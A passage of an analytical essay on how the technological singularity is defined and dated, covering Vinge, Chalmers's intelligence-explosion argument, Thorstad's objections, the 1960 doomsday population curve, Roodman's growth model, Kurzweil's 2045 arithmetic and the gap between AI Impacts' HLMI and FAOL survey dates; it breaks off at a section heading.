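In a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, Vinge made our inability to imagine what follows the singularity central to the idea, calling it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned that other animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. He expected minds greater than ours to increase the speed again, taking us into a future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. He wrote that science-fiction writers had already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate.

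He thought people could still make their best guesses about what lay beyond the wall by considering what he called strong superhumanity, a mind that is better than a human one as well as faster. Speed alone might not be enough. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users might do so together. People might also become superhuman through close connections with computers, or through biological improvements to the brain. He thought connecting people with computers might well be easier than building a superhuman machine from scratch.

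Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave definite years because enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising it within thirty years. He based this range largely on the steady growth of computer hardware and did not give it a probability. Greater-than-human intelligence is a higher standard than the human-level intelligence Kurzweil predicts for 2029.

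Unpredictability is a poor resolution criterion because people failed to predict plenty of events before computers existed. A referee would do better to look for superhuman intelligence, which Vinge called the essence of the singularity. He also described signs of its approach, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level work and new ideas spreading faster. If the singularity was not going to happen, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate increasingly complex design work.

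### Three schools

Writers were using "singularity" for so many things that Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the uses into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from experience | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
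| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Greater intelligence can be used to increase intelligence further | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because it is a prediction about a world that such minds control. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because smarter designers working at the speed of electronics would improve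 chips faster than the old trend.

The schools also treat dates differently. The accelerating-change school extrapolates curves to calendar dates, such as Kurzweil's 2045. The event-horizon school holds that no forecast is reliable beyond a certain point. An intelligence explosion begins when a machine becomes capable enough at design, but Good's argument doesn't give a year for that. He estimated the date separately, so his estimate could be wrong even if his argument was right.

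### Chalmers's steps

The philosopher David Chalmers took up Good's version in *The Singularity* (2010) and broke it into stages. He began with AI at least as intelligent as an average human. He used "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
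2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise applies only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others. A war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban might stop them. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. All three premises could therefore be true even if superintelligence came several decades after human-level AI.

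For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to imitate in detail. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

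The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since improving the way people conceive doesn't make their children more intelligent. Copying a brain isn't either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. He expected machine learning, the method behind today's language models, to be extendible because engineers can improve the learning procedure and train the system for longer. An opponent would have to explain why the method should stop working at around the human level, and Chalmers saw little reason to expect that.

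### From slightly better to far better

The third premise contains Good's doubtful step. Chalmers supports it with his proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that a 10 per cent gain in one generation might lead to only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

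A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a machine starts at level 1 and superintelligence means level 100, a multiple Chalmers gives as an example. Each machine designs one successor, and the first successor is 10 per cent better than the original. In the first row of the table, every later gain is also 10 per cent. In the second row, the gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on). In the third row, the gain halves with each generation.

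| Gain per generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 generations | Generations needed to reach level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 1.3 | 1.6 | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Halves each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never |

In all three cases every machine designs a better one, but with halving gains the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first. In the middle case they eventually exceed any given level, but this would take longer than any civilisation could wait. Good's premises therefore don't establish an explosion without some claim about the size of the gains, such as the proportionality thesis.

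If each of the 49 generations takes a year, superintelligence arrives after about half a century. In 1996 Yudkowsky described a much faster process, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. In his scenario, computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would end the process before the speed became infinite. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 but later marked the article obsolete.

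The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. The same series of machines can show steady percentage gains on one scale and shrinking ones on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Chalmers answers that the scale must agree reasonably well with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also shows that the argument can work without general intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps machines create others with more of that ability and is connected to something people care about.

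### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the gains will probably shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind each improvement grew eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because good ideas become harder to find whoever is looking for them.

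Chalmers had expected this kind of objection and replied that a 10 per cent increase in ability might well produce a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation, since even small differences between people can have large effects. He compared Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest years of computing, when plenty of easy discoveries remained. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. These are good answers. One early success can't show that gains will stay large through dozens of generations.

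But diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion either. To keep progress on chips steady, research effort had to grow eighteenfold over 43 years, which means doubling about every ten years. If machines could do the research, and their number doubled every year, total effort would grow much faster. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. The outcome depends on whether the supply of capable researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

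Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer in this way. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Extra researchers can't remove the delay if they are all waiting for a new chip factory or power station. Thorstad doesn't show that such delays are permanent, but he makes a strong case against an intelligence explosion that takes days or weeks.

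He argues less convincingly that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. One of his examples is the Elo rating used in chess, a logarithmic scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Whether the gains are linear or exponential depends on the scale, a difficulty Chalmers also faced.

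Thorstad disputes the claim that machines will become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His objections therefore count mainly against superintelligence arriving soon after AI+, and much less against an early date for AI+.

### Why the loop and the Turing test can come apart

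Chalmers replaces general intelligence with a specific ability, which also explains how a machine could pass a Turing test without being able to improve AI. The persona prompt that greatly helped GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's games contained only instructions for how to behave in conversation, and nothing suggests that it made the model better at designing language models. Progress in imitation can continue for years without setting off the loop if the machines are poor at engineering.

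In the opposite case, a machine improves AI without passing for human. Chalmers noted that a system with overall intelligence far below ours could start the loop if it could improve itself and each improvement made it better at making the next. He thought it unclear whether such systems would ever exist. One possibility is an AI that writes excellent training software but knows nothing about ordinary life, which a judge could expose by asking about everyday things such as breakfast.

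An ultraintelligent machine, as Good defines it, surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Imitating somebody in conversation is presumably one of these, so such a machine could also pass the Turing test. But machines could start improving machines before any was ultraintelligent, because that requires only ability in design. Some of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence would produce no machine to test, because people themselves would become superhuman through implants or biological improvements.

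### How anyone would know that the loop had begun

Engineers were already using computer-aided design when Vinge wrote in 1993, so machines helping to design other machines can't be the sign of the singularity. A stricter test is whether AI makes AI progress measurably faster. Anthropic looks for a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and in its September 2026 system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, it did not find one. An even stricter test is whether the feedback sustains itself, and Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that it did not yet.

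In the same month, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

A simplified version of Yudkowsky's strong claim helps to show how far these statements disagree. Suppose that human researchers make 100 improvements to AI a year. Each improvement enables machines to make *k* more of the same size, and each of those enables another *k*. As long as *k* is below 1, the yearly total settles at

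100 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 100 ÷ (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, the total is 200, so AI has doubled the pace of progress, which meets Anthropic's yardstick. But if the human researchers then stopped work, their last 100 improvements would lead to 50 more, then 25, and progress would gradually stop. The feedback becomes self-sustaining only when *k* reaches 1. In this model, AI could meet Anthropic's yardstick well before an intelligence explosion began.

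Amodei's claim is compatible with the two negative findings if "starting" means only that *k* is above zero and rising. That would be a fairly weak claim, since computers have contributed to their own design for decades. If he meant that the loop already drives progress, his company's system card is evidence against the claim.

The acceleration is hard to measure because AI companies also hire people and buy chips, either of which can speed up progress. An investigator therefore has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. The share of work that machines do is a poor substitute for this estimate. By the same reasoning as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument, if machines did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would only double in speed. Machines actually take time and people have to check their output, so the speedup would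 be smaller.

The pace of progress may also give little warning. In the simple model, progress is twice as fast at *k* = 0.5 as it would be without machines, 10 times as fast at 0.9 and 100 times as fast at 0.99. A company that watched only for acceleration could therefore see a modest speedup when *k* was already halfway to the point at which the loop sustains itself. The measured pace would also lag behind any rise in *k*, because engineers have to train and test each new model before it can help to build the next.

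## The singularity as a date on a growth curve

Good's argument gives no year for the singularity, so writers who name one often get it by extending a growth curve into the future. Some of these curves become infinite at a definite date, and others only become very large.

### How a curve can reach infinity

A quantity *N* grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*.

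In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate *r* stays the same, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 1 per cent a year doubles about every 70 years and passes a million after nearly 1,400 years. It eventually exceeds any number, but it is finite on every date.

Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of the quantity:

d*N*/d*t* = *kN*².

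The percentage growth rate is now *kN*, so it doubles whenever *N* doubles. The consequence is easiest to see from 1/*N*, which falls by the same amount, *k*, every year. A number that falls steadily must reach zero on a definite date, *t**, and on that date *N* becomes infinite. The solution is

*N* = 1 ÷ (*k*(*t** − *t*)).

If this quantity also starts at 1 and grows by 1 per cent in its first year, *t** is 100 years away. It reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75 and 8 after 87.5, because each doubling takes half the time that remains. It passes 1,000 about five weeks before the end and a million in the last hour.

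This is a finite-time singularity. Any power of *N* above 1 produces one, not just the square. Since no population or economy can be infinite, such an equation must stop being accurate before *t**.

### The population curve of 1960

The best-known forecast of this type appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

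Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Such a population follows an S-shaped curve and settles at a fixed size. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might then be better at overcoming natural dangers, so its percentage growth rate would rise with its size.

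To test this, they collected 24 independent estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for the curve that fitted best. They found

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the solution for growth proportional to the square. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent, which is a remarkably good fit for two millennia of rough figures.

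The date had a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years, so choosing one Friday the 13th was a joke. Von Foerster and colleagues also joked that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Another joke was to run the formula backwards, which gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The next table compares their curve with rounded United Nations estimates of world population. The last column gives the growth rate the curve implies for the year in that row.

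| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

For three decades, the world's population was above the growth curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that it was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993. The two accounts roughly agree, since the actual population and the curve cross in about 1994.

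The growth rate fell below the forecast before the population did. It peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The curve's growth rate reached 2.1 per cent in 1980 and kept climbing, so the real rate was too low from then on. The population itself stayed above the curve for more than a decade after that, so anyone checking only the total would have thought the forecast was doing well even though growth no longer followed the predicted pattern.

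Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population growth had accelerated because better medicine, hygiene and food kept more children alive, not because families were larger. Growth then slowed because parents chose to have fewer children as death rates fell and as contraception and city life spread. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed people would use their growing ability to cooperate to support ever more people.

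They had also hoped to be wrong. They wanted to intensify the debate about population control, and recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. According to IBTimes UK, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. The forecast's failure shows that a curve can closely fit two thousand years of data and still fail as a prediction because people's behaviour changes within the next twenty. It doesn't show that they made a mistake in the calculation, because the forecast was conditional on growth continuing as before.

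News sites revived the forecast in the autumn of 2026 as the date approached. IBTimes UK treats it as an example of how mathematics, public anxiety and presentation can keep an idea alive for decades, not as a literal prediction that humanity will disappear. Origo reports that experts now worry more about falling populations. The United Nations expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, a level the 1960 curve projected for 2009.

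The curve gives about 205 billion people at the start of 2026 and 62 trillion one day before doomsday. Spread over all the land on Earth, the 62 trillion would have about two square metres each. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette later fitted a different curve, which includes regular oscillations around the trend. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives 2052, plus or minus ten years, as the date of a singularity in both population and economic growth. They expected the actual transition to be smoother than the curve, without anything becoming infinite, and thought humanity might already have entered it.

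### World output and the year 2047

Economic output has stayed closer to the old pattern than population has. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a similar curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He did this work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His series, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, for four million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

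Roodman wanted to allow for wars, plagues and lucky inventions, so he added randomness to the equation and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not done so by the year 5000. Across the simulations that started in 10,000 BCE, the median date at which output became infinite was 1527. When he started them from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

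In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) again gives 2047 as the date. He contrasts this with the more common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less, as population growth ends and poorer countries catch up with richer ones.

In the fitted model, the probability that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure accounts only for randomness and imprecision within the model. As Roodman notes, it leaves out the possibility that the model's structure is wrong, which is the obvious thing to suspect when a model predicts infinite output.

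Direct evidence also counts against the structure. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to each date and compared the next figure with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions each time, so the predictions were too low for the growth that the industrial revolution brought. Since 1990 all four figures have been low relative to the predictions. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7 per cent a year. It would have to grow by about 11 per cent a year from its 2019 level to reach the $500 trillion that Roodman's simpler curve without randomness gives for 2037.

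Roodman uses an example to show why growth accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Twice as many workers with twice the equipment and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles this again, so output rises to four. Reinvesting at the same rate now adds four units to each input instead of one, raising each from two to six and output to 36. The next generation would have 42 units of each input and an output of 1,764.

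In this example, output is the square of the inputs, and the inputs grow by the amount of output. This is the equation d*N*/d*t* = *kN*² in steps of one generation. In steps, the numbers become extremely large but are finite after any number of generations. The equation produces infinity only because it treats new ideas as spreading instantly. In a real economy, people take time to adopt new ideas, so output wouldn't reach infinity.

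Economists have usually avoided explosive models. In the standard growth model, developed by Robert Solow, technology improves at a constant rate whatever the size of the economy, so growth also settles at a constant rate. Roodman objects that this assumption predetermines the result and implies that rich societies innovate no faster than poor ones. Solow replied to explosive models that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any limit eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas".

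*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* identifies a more specific weakness. For most of history, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop can make growth accelerate. But richer families now have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to a larger population. A model without that link can explain why growth hasn't accelerated since 1880, even though output has kept rising.

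This objection is convincing for an economy that depends on human researchers. It would no longer be convincing if machines could do the researchers' work, because a rich society could build more machines even if its people had few children. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another economic explosion. But he doesn't use evidence about AI to calculate the 2047 date, so the date depends on the old acceleration returning for a reason that isn't part of the curve.

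Roodman interprets infinity as a sign that the model loses accuracy beyond a certain range, where something it ignores becomes important. To illustrate this, he added natural resources to another version, in which output exploded, used up the resources and then collapsed. He concludes that human history may be unstable, and that output might someday rise very fast, fall very fast, or do one after the other. He therefore doesn't predict that anything will become infinite in 2047. Nor is that year a forecast of human-level AI, though it happens to match the median date for HLMI in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

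A bet on the curve would need a finite event, such as the growth rate reaching a set level. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2043, only four years before the median date for infinite output. At 30 per cent a year, output would double about every two years and eight months. Ordinary economic statistics could settle the bet.

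### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's 2045 also comes from extending a curve, but his curve never becomes infinite. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the principle behind it at length, and Kurzweil summarised it in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). He holds that an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the results of one stage to create the next. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many of the details. He adds that improvements multiply, so one that doubles a computer's speed and another that triples it together make the computer six times as fast.

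*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited (2005)*, the mathematical appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, turns this into equations. It assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Both then grow exponentially. If the money spent on computing also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Computing power then doubles in less and less time, but it remains finite at every date.

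Kurzweil knew about the other kind of curve. The appendix states that growth proportional to the square "results in a singularity". He rejected that curve because infinite knowledge seemed hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matched his data. By his own mathematics, his Singularity isn't a mathematical singularity. He took the name from physics. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he explains that people find it hard to see past the coming change, just as they can't see past the event horizon of a black hole.

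### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a time when technical progress is so fast that people with unenhanced brains can't follow it. He dates it by a different measure. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. *AI Impacts' Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation, which has four steps:

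1. One human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, a generous figure for the human race, perform 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy a computer that performs 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is enough for 10⁹ of these computers. Together they will perform 10³⁵ calculations per second.
4. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives 10⁹, or a billion.

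The arithmetic is correct. In the chosen year, $1,000 buys the equivalent of exactly one human race, so the billion is just the number of times $1,000 goes into a trillion dollars. Nothing in the calculation shows that people would lose track of progress at a billion.

AI Impacts makes a version of the same criticism. On Kurzweil's figures, the computers produced each year would already equal all human brains in the early 2030s, but he says this would not yet be a profound enough expansion of intelligence to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why an expansion on that scale would not transform society when a later one would. It suggests that a billion makes more sense as an upper limit, by which something disruptive should already have happened.

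The next table shows how the date changes with the threshold. The middle column assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every year and keeps Kurzweil's date of 2045 for a factor of a billion. The last column uses the double-exponential formula that he fits to twentieth-century computers in his appendix. Both columns assume that the world spends $10¹² a year throughout.

| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | Doubling every year | Formula in the appendix |
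|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2015 | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2025 | 2034 |
| A million times | 2035 | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 2055 | 2055 |

On an exponential curve, the choice of threshold determines the date. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so if it doubles every year, it reaches a threshold a thousand times lower about ten years earlier. Kurzweil could therefore have justified 2035 or 2055 equally well. The choice of threshold hardly affects the date near a true finite-time singularity, such as the one in the 1960 population curve. That curve passes a trillion people about nine weeks before doomsday and a thousand trillion about an hour and a half before.

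The formula also conflicts slightly with the book, because it gives 2049 rather than 2045 as the year when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. For 2045 it gives about a fortieth of that, which would make the new computers some 24 million times as powerful as all human brains combined. The discrepancy shows that 2045 is a round figure and not the output of an exact calculation, though four years is a small gap for a forecast made four decades ahead.

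With yearly doubling, even large errors in the starting figures have a limited effect on the date. Kurzweil notes that some estimates of the brain's capacity are 100 times lower than his, which would move the date about seven years earlier. The appendix gives a figure 1,000 times higher for a computer that simulates every neuron in detail, which would move it about ten years later.

The speed of doubling matters much more. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, by 2020. Getting from there to 10²⁶ takes about 33 doublings, which would finish in 2045 if each took nine months, in 2053 if each took a year, and in 2086 if each took two years.

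### Whether the trend can last

The main criticism of the law of accelerating returns is that exponential growth always ends. A population that follows an S-shaped curve grows almost exponentially at first. When it has reached 1 per cent of its final size, its growth rate is only 1 per cent lower than that of a true exponential, a difference too small to detect in real data. A long record of exponential growth therefore can't show that the growth will continue.

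Kurzweil relies on new technologies taking over from those that reach their limits. This has happened several times in computing, so it is reasonable to expect it again. But the pattern comes from one industry, and no known law guarantees that a successor will be ready when chips stop improving. The population curve had a much longer record and still failed within a few decades.

Kurzweil said that the twentieth century contained twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, that the next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and that the twenty after that would take only seven. Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if the intervals keep shrinking. Halving them each time gives 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on, which adds up to 28 years, so the world would make infinite progress by 2028.

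This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's wording, but it doesn't apply to his underlying rule, that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, successive blocks of twenty years' worth of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Each interval is more than half as long as the one before, and their total grows without limit, so there is no date at which progress becomes infinite. The rule gives roughly 15,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century, close to Kurzweil's figure of 20,000. It is unclear whether anyone can measure a "year of progress", because he compares inventions as different as transistors and gene sequencing on a single scale, and the result depends on which inventions he counts and how he weighs them.

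*Machines of Loving Grace (2025)*, a critical chapter on Kurzweil's forecasts, adds that he presents the Singularity as inevitable, not just likely. Even a reliable hardware trend couldn't show that it is inevitable, since Kurzweil himself calls hardware necessary but not sufficient. He expected brain research to supply the software, but AI Impacts points out that he never compared the pace of that research with the pace of hardware, so his argument doesn't establish that the software would be ready in time.

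### The 16 years between Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a machine will match the range and subtlety of one human mind, a step he calls "just the precursor". By 2045, he expects the total amount of new machine intelligence to far exceed that of the whole human race. The first date depends on software as well as hardware, while he calculates the second from the price of computers and the amount people spend on them.

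He expects an intelligence explosion between 2029 and 2045, but he didn't calculate the second date by estimating how long machines would take to redesign themselves and adding that to 2029. Progress might become too fast for people to follow long before 2045 if machines improved themselves quickly, or much later if they met severe bottlenecks. The 16 years are therefore the gap between two separate forecasts, not an estimate of how long an intelligence explosion would last.

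Kurzweil has kept both dates. Mediafax reports that his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps 2045. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by his forecasts.

He has been less consistent about the size of the change he expects in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The figure is a millionfold both in a Guardian interview that Mediafax quotes and in the September 2026 report. If he means the same thing by intelligence each time, he has lowered the threshold a thousandfold without moving the date. With yearly doubling, that is equivalent to postponing the original forecast by ten years.

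## Surveys and forecasts that ask about more than one definition

Kurzweil calculated his two dates by different methods, so the 16 years between them don't show how much the choice of definition affects the date. Better evidence comes from groups that estimate dates for two definitions at about the same time. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers this way since 2016, and two of its questions that mean nearly the same thing have produced dates many decades apart.

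### AI Impacts' two questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey. It was answered by 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,714 forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 forecast when full automation of labor (FAOL) would.

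HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL applies the same standard to every occupation. For both questions, respondents had to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

The median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

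The two sets of figures seem inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can knead dough, order flour, serve customers and decide which of these to do next, so they can do a baker's whole job. The same reasoning applies to every other occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It might even arrive earlier, because HLMI also requires machines to do tasks that aren't part of any occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI, but the survey's respondents put it lower.

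Differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain this. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, explains that the survey assigned people to questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views on average. Random assignment also means that few, if any, respondents saw both questions and had a chance to notice the conflict.

The survey was otherwise fairly careful. AI Impacts hid the topic in its invitations and paid people to take part, and about 15 per cent of those invited did so in 2023. It also tested the questions on volunteers who described their thinking aloud. A sloppy questionnaire is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, which also appeared in the surveys before and after.

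### What might explain the 69 years

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They write that if the two definitions describe the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that people's answers depend on how the question is worded. But respondents may see less connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions imply. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* discussed the gap under the heading "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL". The journal version changed the heading to "Differences Between HLMI and FAOL", which doesn't specify a cause.

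Grace and colleagues also point out that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group could allow for wars and other disasters, which would make their dates later. This probably explains only part of the gap, because even the 10 per cent dates differ by ten years, and to account for that, respondents would have had to expect very serious disruption very soon.

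The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimate a date for that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question, whereas someone who reads "every task" without such preparation may think of typical tasks and forget the hardest ones to automate. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions.

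The survey measured one framing effect directly. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. The other half estimated its chance of arriving within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both halves used the same definition, but the 50 per cent date was 2040 (17 years away) for those who named years and 2057 (34 years away) for those who estimated chances. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

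The published date also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so their date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50 per cent. A sceptical minority can make that date considerably later. Suppose six people out of ten give a 70 per cent chance by 2060 and the other four give 5 per cent. The average is 44 per cent, so the group's date falls after 2060, although most of its members think the event will probably happen by then.

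Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement. This is especially important for FAOL because its date of 2116 was 93 years away, while half the respondents were usually asked about no more than 50 years ahead. Beyond that point, their curves depend mainly on the shape the researchers chose.

Two other results in the survey fit the HLMI date better than the FAOL date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, while the median forecasts were 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. Respondents also gave a median chance of 60 per cent that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Unless such machines were very expensive,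 it is hard to see why any occupation would still need people, yet the median date for FAOL is 69 years after the one for HLMI.

Both questions told respondents to ignore adoption, so a delay between an invention and its effect on jobs can't account for the gap. Readers can easily make this mistake. Viveusa's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* explains the two dates by saying, perhaps correctly, that jobs won't necessarily disappear as soon as machines can outperform people.

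The evidence suggests that the wording of the questions strongly affected the answers, though nobody has shown which part of the wording was responsible. Neither 2047 nor 2116 is therefore a settled opinion that AI researchers would give regardless of how they were asked.

### The survey published in September 2026

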